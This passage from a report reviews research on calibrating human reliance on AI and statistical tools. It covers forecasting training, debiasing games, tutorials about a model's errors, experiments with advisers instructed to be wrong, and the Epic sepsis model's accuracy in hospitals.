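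So a better leaflet would not replace training, although the 24% and the gynaecologists' 87% are not comparable, because the gynaecologists chose from four options. Chapman and Liu's result also suggests that some operators would struggle even when given counts. For them, it might be better to print the positive predictive value, calculated for their workplace, than to keep teaching them to derive it.

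Researchers have also disagreed about whether natural frequencies are the best format. Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, contrasts two publications from that year. A review by the Cochrane network, which summarises medical evidence, concluded that health professionals and the public understood natural frequencies better than probabilities, while an article in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* argued against them. Differences in the task explain much of this conflict. The *Annals* article was about the benefits and harms of treatments, where readers compare two risks and don't have to combine a base rate with an error rate. Natural frequencies help by simplifying that step, so they lose this advantage when the task is to compare treatments, and a plain percentage may well be clearer. An operator's course should therefore reserve natural frequencies for teaching how likely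 a flag is to be correct.

### A 45-minute module for forecasters

Many judgements have to be made without known error rates. A caseworker judging whether a family will be in crisis within a year has to estimate the probability from scattered evidence, and so does an intelligence analyst. In 2011 IARPA, an agency that funds research for the US intelligence services, began a forecasting tournament between five university-based groups. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, used the tournament to run experiments on its volunteers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the first two years, in which the volunteers put probabilities on 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

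The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in groups, and to receive probability training, a different course on imagining scenarios, or no training. The probability module took about 45 minutes and included questions to check understanding. Its main lessons were these:

- Start from a reference class, which is a set of comparable past cases, and ask how often the event happened in it.
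- Average several estimates where they exist, for example from models, polls and expert panels.
- Where the question concerns a quantity that changes over time, extrapolate from its past values, with caution.
- Watch for base-rate neglect, for overconfidence, and for confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes.

The course also explained calibration, so that forecasters could check their own. They could see how they were doing from their Brier scores, which compare each forecast with what happened. The score is the sum of the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the outcome, with 1 for what occurred and 0 for what did not. For a forecaster who gave an event a 90% chance, it is

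if the event happens: (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

if it does not: (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62

A score of zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Always saying 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. In an example from *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), a later paper on the same tournament, a forecast of 75% scores 0.125 if the event happens. The same forecast scores 1.125 if it does not.

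The rule penalises overconfidence heavily. Suppose a forecaster says 90% about events that happen 70% of the time. The average score is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1.62 = 0.50, no better than saying 50% every time, even though the forecaster favoured the correct outcome on most questions. Saying 70% would have scored 0.42. Mellers and colleagues found that when real forecasters said 100% early in the life of a question, they were right only about 70% of the time, which gives an even worse average score of about 0.6.

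### What the module gained and for how long

The table gives the average scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Lower is better.

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone, untrained | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 1, in teams, untrained | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Year 1, in teams, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
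| Year 2, alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Year 2, in teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Year 2, in teams, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Training lowered the scores of people working alone by 6% to 10%, depending on the period. The tournament went on for two more years, and trained individuals beat untrained ones in all four years, by 6% to 12%. Training also reduced overconfidence and improved resolution, the ability to give clearly different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't.

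These are modest gains. In the last week of the second year's questions, working in a team improved an untrained forecaster's score from 0.26 to 0.16, while training improved a lone forecaster's from 0.26 to 0.24. But the module took less than an hour and teams take a lot of organising, so the training looks worthwhile. In the later years, training helped both newcomers and people who had already forecast for a year, whereas practice alone did not help, as the experienced forecasters were no more accurate than newcomers in the same condition.

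The benefit of the training lasted through two tournaments of eight to ten months each, which Mellers and colleagues call its most impressive aspect. A single short lesson may not achieve this on its own, because forecasters could also reopen the module whenever they liked, the project gave them a new version each year, and they kept receiving scores on their own forecasts. Operators would need similar access to the material and regular feedback, but many of them rarely learn how their cases turned out.

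It is hard to tell which lesson improved the forecasts. In the fourth year, trained forecasters marked which principle lay behind each forecast they explained. Forecasts that rested on a reference class were more accurate than others, while the political science lessons the project had added by then showed no benefit. This fits the idea that base rates are the part worth teaching, but the forecasters chose when to look up a base rate, and those who did may have been more careful in general. In the first year, among people working alone who answered enough questions, the scenario course did about as well as the probability course (an 11% gain against 10%). Mellers and colleagues, who also counted people working in groups, found probability training somewhat better.

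One question from the first year shows how a course in base rates can look like a failure in a single case. Forecasters had to estimate the chance that a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best of them started at about 20%, the historical rate for a four-month period, and sensibly went lower as the weeks passed. Then, on 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which settled the question even though it had specified a civilian. Trained teams scored 1.44, equivalent to a forecast of 15%, which was worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone. The trained teams had not necessarily reasoned badly, since events with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven. Managers who judged an operator by one such miss would draw the wrong conclusion, as would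 operators who judged a system that way.

The volunteers were also an unusual group. All had a degree, nearly two-thirds had some postgraduate education, 83% were men, and they had completed about two hours of tests to take part. People who are required to take a course may benefit less from it.

### Debiasing in one session

IARPA also funded a more ambitious attempt to reduce the biases themselves with one training session. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared a 30-minute video with a computer game that took about an hour. The video defined three biases, showed them in acted scenes and suggested remedies, such as considering alternative explanations. In the game, the player investigated a missing neighbour and made decisions that were prone to the same biases. After each level, the player learned how biased those decisions had been and practised on further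 problems.

The first experiment covered the habit of explaining people's behaviour by their character and overlooking their situation, the belief that one is less biased than other people, and confirmation bias. The second, with a new game and video, covered the assumption that others think as one does, judging probability by resemblance (a common cause of base-rate neglect), and anchoring. About 240 people finished the laboratory session in each experiment. They took a test of the three biases before the training, straight afterwards, and again online after eight weeks in the first experiment or twelve weeks in the second.

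| Fall in overall bias score | Straight after | 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 46% | 35% |
| First experiment, video | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment, game | 32% | 24% |
| Second experiment, video | 26% | 19% |

Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of each fall in bias may come from taking the test a second and third time. The comparison between the game and the video is more reliable because the researchers assigned people to them at random, although the game took twice as long. The two did equally well on anchoring.

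The researchers also tested whether people could recognise the biases and tell them apart. The video improved this more than the game did. In the first experiment, viewers' scores rose from 35 to 69 out of 100 and players' from 36 to 59, and the second experiment showed the same pattern. Straight after training, the viewers were therefore better at naming the biases but still committed them more than the players did. An employer who checked the course with a quiz on definitions would have picked the less effective version. In the Berlin simulator experiments, too, practice changed behaviour more than a warning did.

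### Does the lesson transfer?

A long-standing objection to this kind of training is that people learn to spot a bias only in the examples they were taught with. Morewedge and colleagues review the evidence for this objection. Weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain but overconfident about general knowledge. Physicians, like untrained patients, change their minds about a treatment when it is described by its death rate rather than its survival rate. People who have learned the right rule often fail to see that it applies to a new problem. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman has argued that training works when something prompts people to think about bias, but that nothing in ordinary life does this.

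The training transferred to some extent within the laboratory. The first game taught three of the six kinds of confirmation-bias problem in the test. Scores on the other three kinds also improved, and were still better two months later. But the participants knew they were taking a test of their judgement, which is the kind of prompt the critics have in mind.

In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested the first game without prompting students to apply it. They offered the game to business students at HEC Paris, supposedly to improve their managerial decisions. Within a few weeks of the sessions, the students also worked on an unannounced case in one of their regular courses, with a different teacher and no mention of the game. In the case, each student led a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race on a cold day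 or withdraw at a large cost. The story and the payoffs favoured racing. Students could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold only by comparing two graphs drawn to different scales. The case was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*.

Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* at first described this as a 29% reduction, but the journal's current abstract gives 19%, which matches the two percentages. The game changed the decision of roughly one student in seven or eight, and most players still made the wrong choice. The effect was not reliably weaker in students who had played more than six weeks earlier (63.2% raced) than in those who had played within the previous 11 days (56.8%).

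Students had picked their own training sessions, so the more capable ones might have signed up for the early dates. Sellier and colleagues found the same result when they adjusted for grades and for a test of reflective thinking, and when they looked only at students who had played the game within a day before or after the case. In that small group of 50, half of the trained students chose to race, compared with 86% of the untrained ones. This makes self-selection a less likely explanation, though random assignment would have been better.

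A bigger problem is that the case had only one right answer, the cautious one, so any course that made students more hesitant would have produced the same figures. The trained students were less confident in their decisions, and they wrote down fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average against 2.07) without reliably adding more against it. Sellier and colleagues found that lower confidence did not explain the effect, but confidence in a decision is not the same as willingness to take a risk. A second case, in which the data supported racing, would have tested directly whether the course had just made students more cautious. Studies of AI advice that count only over-reliance have the same gap.

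### From these courses to AI output

Hardly anyone seems to have tried these courses on people who work with AI. It is very hard to find experiments from 2025 and 2026 that give operators natural-frequency training, the forecasters' module or a debiasing game and then measure whether they rely on AI appropriately. What follows is therefore inferred from studies of other tasks.

Training in natural frequencies needs the least adaptation for operators of AI systems. An AI supplier's leaflet gives the same kinds of percentages as a mammogram problem, and a nurse responding to a sepsis alert has to do the same calculation as the gynaecologists. The local base rate is usually missing, and the hospital would have to look it up because a general course can't provide it.

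The forecasters' module is further from an operator's task, because it taught people to produce their own probabilities, whereas an operator has to judge the software's. The Brier score can still help, since a hospital could use it to compare the accuracy of the software's probabilities with that of its staff's. But a lesson against overconfidence could backfire if operators applied it to the software and began to discount a 95% confidence score from a system that is right 95% of the time.

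Debiasing games have the same difficulty, and it is more serious. The six biases did not include automation bias. The closest was anchoring, since the software's answer is often the first number an operator sees. In the classic anchoring experiments, however, the first number is arbitrary and is best ignored. An estimate from a good AI system is evidence, so an operator who had learned to resist it as an anchor would discard useful information.

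## Experiments on teaching people one model's accuracy, confidence scores and errors

Base rates are relevant to any system, but an operator also has to learn about the particular model they will use. They need to know how often it is right, how far its confidence scores can be trusted and which cases it tends to get wrong. Most attempts to teach this have been online experiments in which people make a series of predictions with a model's help. The results are easier to interpret alongside evidence of how people use a model's figures without training.

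### How untrained people read a model's figures

A supplier usually reports a model's accuracy on held-out data, which are cases the developers set aside for testing. The accuracy an operator observes in use can differ from that figure. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran large randomised experiments on how stated and observed accuracy affect laypeople's trust in a model. They varied both, and measured trust by asking participants about it and by counting how often participants changed a prediction to match the model's. Both kinds of accuracy affected trust, and the effect of the stated accuracy could depend on the accuracy participants had observed.

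Many systems also show a confidence score with each output. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) tested how people use these scores together with a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy they observe. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, predicted in 40 cases whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. For each case they read a profile, made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and confidence score, and then gave a final answer. They also estimated how likely the model was to be right. The experiment had eight versions, which combined two levels of each of the three figures.

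The confidence scores changed people's estimates of whether the model was right, but had no reliable effect on how much they said they trusted it or how often they followed it. Stated and observed accuracy affected all three. Once people had seen the model at work, its observed accuracy generally had the largest effect on whether they followed it.

Ignoring the confidence scores can be reasonable, because models' raw scores are often badly calibrated. If the model is well calibrated, though, it means ignoring the only figure specific to the case at hand. The weight people put on observed accuracy is harder to defend, as Rechkemmer and Yin point out, because it came from a small number of cases, with only 20 in the experiment's first block. A model that is right 70% of the time will get between 11 and 17 cases right in about nine out of ten blocks of that size, so one operator's experience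 might suggest an accuracy of 55% and another's 85%. A trainer could show this by giving each trainee a different 20 cases from the same model's records and comparing how many the model got right in each set.

Clinicians seem to react to confidence scores, at least low ones. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 American clinicians, most of them radiologists, classified ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. They classified ten images alone, then four sets of ten with a model whose overall accuracy was 81%. In the first of these four sets, they saw only the model's answer. In the other three, they also saw its probability for each diagnosis, and the last two sets added the suspected location of the tumour.

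When the model's highest probability was below 90%, the clinicians trusted it slightly less than when they saw no probabilities (by 0.16 points on a five-point scale), agreed with it slightly less, and spent longer on the image. Probabilities of 90% or more had no reliable effect on trust or agreement, although Rezaeian and colleagues write in their abstract that trust rose substantially. Diagnostic accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower with these high scores, which the researchers attribute to over-reliance.

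That conclusion needs better evidence. The confidence scores came from the images and were not assigned at random, so the high-confidence images may have differed from the others in many ways. The clinicians also always saw the images with scores after the set without them. The researchers report a larger fall in accuracy for low-confidence images, 8.7 points, but treat it as chance, which is odd and may be a misprint. The finding that a low score makes clinicians slow down is more believable. Whether they should slow down depends on whether low-scoring outputs are wrong more often at their own hospital, and a trainer would need local calibration figures to tell them.

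### Lessons built from a model's own patterns

Some models find patterns that people don't know about, and a tutorial could teach people these patterns. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tried this with hotel reviews. Half were written by real guests and half by people paid to imagine a stay. People are poor at telling these apart, but a fairly simple model was right 86% of the time. It had learned, for example, that the word "Chicago" suggests a fake, because people who imagine a visit tend to name the city instead of particular places in it.

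The researchers tested five tutorials against no training, using 480 online workers. One tutorial listed rules, for example that genuine reviews contain more about the layout of rooms and fake ones use more superlatives. Three others each consisted of ten example reviews. The trainee first judged each review and then saw the right answer and the model's answer, with the ten most influential words in colour. The fifth combined rules and examples. Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help.

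Trained people got about 60% right, which was better than the untrained group, but the difference was reliable only for people given the rules and people given randomly chosen examples. Two algorithms for choosing examples did no better than random choice. One chose examples to cover the model's most important words, and the other also repeated those words at intervals. Of the people given both rules and examples, 90% called the tutorial useful, although they scored no higher than the others. Asking trainees whether they liked the tutorial would therefore have revealed little about its effect.

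A smaller study, in which 16 students thought aloud as they worked, helps to explain the weak result. All 12 who saw examples were confused about why particular words counted as signs of a fake, and seven of them resorted to memorising words or matching patterns. Memorising "Chicago" as a suspicious word doesn't help people notice a vague mention of "downtown", which they could do if they knew why "Chicago" was suspicious.

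In a second experiment, another 480 workers took the combined tutorial, and most groups then got live help. Accuracy rose to about 70% when the words important to the model were highlighted in one colour for "genuine" and another for "fake". Adding the model's verdict, the rules and a statement that the model was about 86% accurate did not reliably raise accuracy further. A participant who always copied the verdict would have done much better than the average participant. People in an earlier experiment had reached similar accuracy with live help and hardly any training, so the tutorial may have added little to the live help.

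The model happened to classify all the tutorial's example reviews correctly, so trainees learned what it relies on but not when it fails, which operators also need to know. Lai and colleagues also found that tutorials and explanations from this simple model helped people more than those from a more complex model with higher accuracy (91%). Most of today's systems are far more complex than either, so a list of influential words is less likely to teach people much. The 2025 deepfake study suggests that the idea can still work if the lesson is short and selective.

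### Teaching where the model goes wrong

Hussein Mozannar and colleagues at MIT and IBM worked on the other half of the problem. They designed an onboarding method, a short course for new users, that looks for the kinds of case in which people rely on a model when they shouldn't or ignore it when they should follow it. MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* describes the steps:

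1. People do the task with the model's help, for example deciding whether a blurry street photo contains a traffic light, while the researchers record each answer.
2. Software arranges the cases so that similar ones lie close together, and searches for regions where people rely on the model wrongly.
3. A language model describes each region as a rule, such as to ignore the AI when the picture shows a highway at night. It refines the rule by comparing cases inside the region with similar ones outside.
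4. New users practise on cases from each region. When they get one wrong, they see the correct answer and how often people and the model are right on cases of that kind.
5. At the end they repeat the exercises they got wrong.

The figures in the fourth step matter because an operator who knows only a model's error rate can't tell when to overrule it. If a model is right on 60% of night-time highway pictures, a person should ignore it on those pictures if they are right on 75% of them, but not if they are right on 50%.

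Participants in all five groups first saw a card with the model's accuracy on broad categories of case. The onboarding then improved people's accuracy on the traffic-light pictures by about 5% without slowing them down. Another group had no onboarding but saw live recommendations on screen about when to trust the model. They did worse and took longer than people who had only the card. People who had both the onboarding and the recommendations showed no reliable improvement. Mozannar thinks the recommendations confused people and that people dislike being told what to do.

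The method worked less well when people answered multiple-choice questions with ChatGPT, perhaps because ChatGPT's explanations already gave some indication of whether to trust an answer. It also needs plenty of recorded cases, which a hospital with a new system won't have. Each rule describes the errors of one version of a model, so it may no longer hold after an update.

General lessons in how machine learning works don't have to be rewritten for each model. Chiang and Yin (2022) tested such lessons in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*. According to He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, the lessons reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task but made no difference to those who were not. This may be because people learn from a general lesson to be careful but not which answers to doubt, and only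 those who know the task can work that out. In a related experiment by Chiang and colleagues, a brief, narrower session explained that a model may do worse on data unlike those it was built on, and people then relied on the model less when they met such data. This suggests giving operators both a general course and a description of the cases their model was built on.

In 2024, He and colleagues used hotel reviews to test a debugging exercise, the most hands-on of these lessons. The results supported none of their three hypotheses about it. Participants judged ten reviews with an AI that was right on eight of them, did the exercise, and then judged ten more. Their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. Before the exercise, they accepted 38% of the correct suggestions that contradicted their first answer, and afterwards they accepted 30%. They did not get better at rejecting wrong suggestions either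 (64% before and 61% after).

The exercise clearly did not help, but it may not have done harm. A control group judged the same eight practice reviews without feedback, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the two groups' changes in reliance. Some of the fall may therefore come from tiredness, since sessions averaged 51 minutes, or from a harder second set of reviews.

The feedback may have been part of the problem. Participants learned, for instance, that the AI had misjudged the significance of the word "the" in a particular review. A correction like that gives no rule for the next review, whereas Mozannar's trainees learned about a type of case they could recognise. The exercise also didn't correct participants' estimate of the AI's overall accuracy, which stayed at about six reviews in ten.

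### Correcting people's view of their own skill

To decide when to overrule a model, an operator also has to judge their own ability. In the 2023 experiment, He and colleagues gave 249 online workers difficult logic questions with advice from an AI that was right on four out of six. After the first six questions, participants estimated how many they had got right. Those who overestimated their score had got only 45% of their final answers right. They had switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with about half for everyone else.

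Some participants then had a four-question tutorial that showed them the correct answers and explained any mistakes they made. The tutorial made their estimates of their own scores more accurate. On the next six questions, people who had overrated themselves did somewhat better, but people who had underrated themselves did much worse.

| | Overrated themselves: before | After | Underrated themselves: before | After |
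|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 46% | 51% | 73% | 55% |
| Accepted right advice | 24% | 36% | 68% | 45% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 29% | 52% | 72% | 30% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed | 31% | 36% | 47% | 48% |

After the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses, the gains of those who overrated themselves were not statistically significant, but the losses of the other group were.

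He and colleagues explain the difference by what each group learned. People who had overrated themselves learned that they made more mistakes than they thought, which gave them a reason to listen to the AI. Those who had underrated themselves learned that they were better than they thought and saw the AI fail on two of the four tutorial questions, so they may have concluded that they were also better than the AI. The researchers recommend that a tutorial cover the strengths and weaknesses of both the person and the system.

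The recommendation is sensible, but the last row of the table doesn't fit the explanation. If those who underrated themselves had lost faith in the AI, they should have switched to its answers less often. They switched just as often as before, but now tended to do so in the wrong cases.

Chance could produce the same pattern, through regression to the mean. The researchers sorted people by comparing their estimate with their score on only six questions, so anyone who had a lucky first round was likely to be classed as underrating themselves. For example, someone who has a 57% chance of getting each question right, the average in this experiment, and who always estimates a score of four will get five or six right about one time in five. That person would be put in the underrating group and would probably do worse on the next six questions, with or without a tutorial. Unlucky people would be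 put in the overrating group and would probably improve.

The researchers reported the before-and-after comparison only for participants who had the tutorial. The same comparison for those who had no tutorial could have shown how much of the change was due to chance. When the researchers compared everyone's results on the second six questions, the tutorial had no reliable effect. They also reported that better self-assessment accounted for 59% of the gain in accuracy among people who had overrated themselves. But they calculated self-assessment as the estimated score minus the actual score, so a higher actual score automatically changes both self-assessment and accuracy.

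The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that telling modest people how good they are makes them use an AI badly. It is better evidence for its premise that people who overrate themselves ignore good advice, although regression to the mean inflates that difference too. A trainer could avoid the problem by showing operators their own record next to the model's, separately for each type of case and over far more than six cases.

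### Assistants that are always wrong

In several of these lessons, people saw the right answers as they practised. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) tested what happens when people don't see the answers. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser in a chat window. One question asked which is smoother, a billiard ball or a model of the Earth reduced to the same size.

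In the first three experiments, the researchers instructed the adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth conversation it always argued against the student's answer, and the researchers recorded how often students switched. Some students saw the correct answer after each conversation and others did not.

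| How often students switched in the last conversation | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, correct answers shown | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, not shown | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, correct answers shown | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3, not shown | 38% | not tested | 48% |

The first two experiments ended with a question the student had felt unsure about, and the adviser was wrong for about half of the students. The third ended with the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always wrong. In that experiment, the researchers randomly chose which students would see the correct answers.

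Without feedback, the adviser's record made no reliable difference (the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance). In the second experiment, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as convincing as one that had been right four times. The instructions had told these students to think critically because the adviser might be wrong, so a general warning was not enough to protect them.

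Students without feedback did notice some of the errors. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first four conversations, they followed the always-right one 83% of the time and the always-wrong one 53%. Afterwards they also rated the always-wrong one as mistaken more often. They resisted some bad arguments but didn't conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough of their own answer to keep it, but not to judge the adviser unreliable until someone confirms the mistake.

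Feedback also had a drawback. In the third experiment, the adviser with a perfect record was wrong in the last conversation. Two-thirds of the students who had seen that record confirmed gave up a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of, compared with 38% of those who had no feedback. Relying on the record was reasonable, but it made people more vulnerable to the one exceptional error. An operator of a very accurate system is in a similar position, which is a reason to teach the types of case in which the system fails as well as its overall accuracy.

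A fourth experiment used GPT-5 and adults recruited online, all of whom saw the correct answers. When the AI disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83% switched to its answer. By the last conversation, 90% followed the AI that had always been right, and 55% followed the one that had been right half the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in these assistants and lose it when they see evidence of errors.

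In He and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, by contrast, people underestimated the AI from the start and switched to its answer in only a third of disagreements. This may be largely because that AI gave a one-word verdict with highlighted words, while GPT-4.5 gave arguments for its answers. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, 17% of students who saw only a line stating the AI's answer switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation with it. Training may therefore have to reduce people's trust in a chat assistant but raise their trust in a bare risk score. Trainers could test how people use the system before writing the course, to find out which is needed.

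### When outcomes arrive late or never

Few workplaces give feedback as quickly and clearly as these experiments did. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, mention college admissions and long-term investment, where results take years. Some outcomes never appear. A college can't see how an applicant it rejected would have done, and a child-protection worker who closes a case may never hear of the family again. By the time outcomes do arrive, the supplier may have retrained the model.

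Lu and Yin studied how people decide whether to rely on a model when they have no information about its accuracy. Online workers made 20 speed-dating predictions that most people feel sure about, and then ten more. The researchers had set the model to agree with the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of the first 20. The more often the model had agreed with participants' confident answers, the more they relied on it later.

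This is a fair method if the confident answers are right, but some of the 20 were questions that most people get wrong with great confidence. On those questions, a model looked better if it made the same mistake than if it gave the right answer. Experienced staff may judge a new system in the same way, by whether it agrees with them on the cases they consider obvious, and would then undervalue it where it could improve on their judgement.

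In a second experiment, Lu and Yin removed this effect by telling participants, after the first 20 predictions, how accurate the model had been overall (either 50% or 80%). Participants' reliance then depended mostly on that figure and no longer on their agreement with the model. An employer could report overall accuracy to operators each month, even if it can't trace the outcome of each case for each operator.

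Such a report can mislead if it covers only cases that somebody followed up. In the screening clinic with the 1% base rate, the specialist sees only flagged patients, so the nurse would hear about many false alarms and no misses. The nurse would then learn to distrust the flags and to trust their absence too much. Checking unflagged patients at random would be a slow way to correct this, because the clinic would have to examine about 890 of them to find one miss.

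Old cases with known outcomes would be a better source of feedback. Trainers could have operators work through them with the model's output and show the correct answer after each, as Mozannar's onboarding does. Trainers could include more misses than occur in practice, so that trainees see some, but should then tell them the real rate. None of these experiments tested whether the benefit of such practice lasts for months after the feedback stops, so the sessions may need repeating.

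### Crowdworkers and professionals

Most participants in these experiments were online workers or students, and little depended on their answers. Lai and colleagues paid $2.50 plus five cents for each correct review. Jones and colleagues paid nothing for accuracy, and recruited psychology students for three of their four experiments. A radiologist who could miss a cancer has better reasons to check the model's answers than these participants had, and knows far more about the task.

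Some evidence supports this objection. A 2025 survey found weaker automation bias among domain experts doing familiar tasks. Jones and colleagues' data suggest one reason. When people were only 50% confident of their answer, the AI was about as persuasive arguing for a falsehood as for the truth, but when they were 90% confident, it was about 17 percentage points more persuasive arguing for the truth. People who know something about the subject can partly check the advice against what they know, so they are likely to depend less on outside feedback.

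But organisations often want an AI for the cases their experts find hard, and in those cases the expert is in a position closer to the student's. Experts were not immune in the older research that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, either. The clinicians in Rezaeian and colleagues' study saw the model's answers but were right about 74% of the time in the set without probabilities, below the model's overall accuracy of 81%. Like Lai's crowdworkers, they did not get the full benefit of a model that was often better than they were.

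Low stakes probably affect some results more than others. Percentages such as the 89% who followed an assistant that had always been wrong are poor predictions of what a nurse or a pilot would do. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more informative, because participants in both groups were equally unmotivated. The differences between groups could still change with professionals, who might study a tutorial more carefully or find feedback on easy cases unnecessary. A hospital could test whether feedback helps its own staff by having all of them work through the same archived cases and showing the correct answers to a randomly chosen half. It could then compare how the two groups handle new cases, including some that the model gets wrong.

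## Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

In the online experiments, researchers knew the right answers and could tell participants how accurate the model was, but hospital staff have to rely on figures from a supplier who may have tested the system on different patients. The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-documented case of how this can go wrong. Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths. Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model recalculates a score for every patient every 15 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has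 chosen.

### The Michigan validation

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues there published an independent test on 38,455 stays in their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The two figures are based on different definitions of sepsis. Epic had used billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to show whether and when a patient became septic.

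Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) lists the other results. At a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, sensitivity was 33%, specificity 83% and positive predictive value 12%. In counts that a nurse could use, this means:

| Of 1,000 hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
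| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis, and two-thirds of the patients with sepsis did not trigger an alert in time. Clinicians had also spotted most of the 22 flagged patients with sepsis themselves. Only about five of the 22 had not received antibiotics promptly, so staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

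The burden is heavier if staff reassess a patient every time the score passes the threshold. They would then have to make 109 assessments to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next four hours.

According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic disputed the study because the Michigan team had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alerts. Lower thresholds do have this effect, and an Epic report quoted by Aquino gives a positive predictive value of 16% at a threshold of 4% and 50% at 40%. But the model already missed 67% of cases at the Michigan threshold and would have missed more at a higher one.

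The company also pointed to lower mortality at a health system in South Carolina. A before-and-after study published in 2023 found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced the alerts. Dutta and colleagues warn that the study identified patients by billing codes, and that greater attention to sepsis may have added milder cases to the count, which would lower the death rate even if the alerts saved no lives.

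### More alerts when COVID-19 arrived

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether alerts had increased. They counted at most one alert per patient per day, at a threshold of 6.

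Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, 953 of 10,159 patients (9%) triggered an alert on an average day. Three weeks after it, 1,363 of 6,634 (21%) triggered one. On a 30-bed ward, that is a rise from about three patients a day to about six. The first version of the model had fixed coefficients, so it gave the same score to the same readings throughout. Alerts became more common because the patients had changed, which is an example of dataset shift.

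The share rose partly because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so many of the healthier patients were gone. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share to 14%. The rest of the rise came from about 410 additional alerts a day, presumably because the remaining patients were sicker.

Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so nobody can tell from their figures whether an alert had become more or less trustworthy. The next table starts from the Michigan counts and changes the patients in two hypothetical ways. The second row doubles the number of patients with sepsis. The third replaces 200 of the patients without sepsis with 200 who have a viral illness, half of whom trigger a false alert.

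| Of 1,000 patients | Alerts | Alerts with sepsis | Positive predictive value | Sepsis among patients without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 181 | 22 | 12% | 5% |
| Twice as much sepsis | 192 | 44 | 23% | 11% |
| 200 patients with a viral illness | 247 | 22 | 9% | 6% |

Alerts increase in both cases, but in one they become nearly twice as likely to be right, and in the other they become less reliable. Nurses and managers can't tell which has happened until somebody checks how many of the flagged patients had sepsis. Even accurate alerts might not have helped much in 2020, because hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis.

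### The second version

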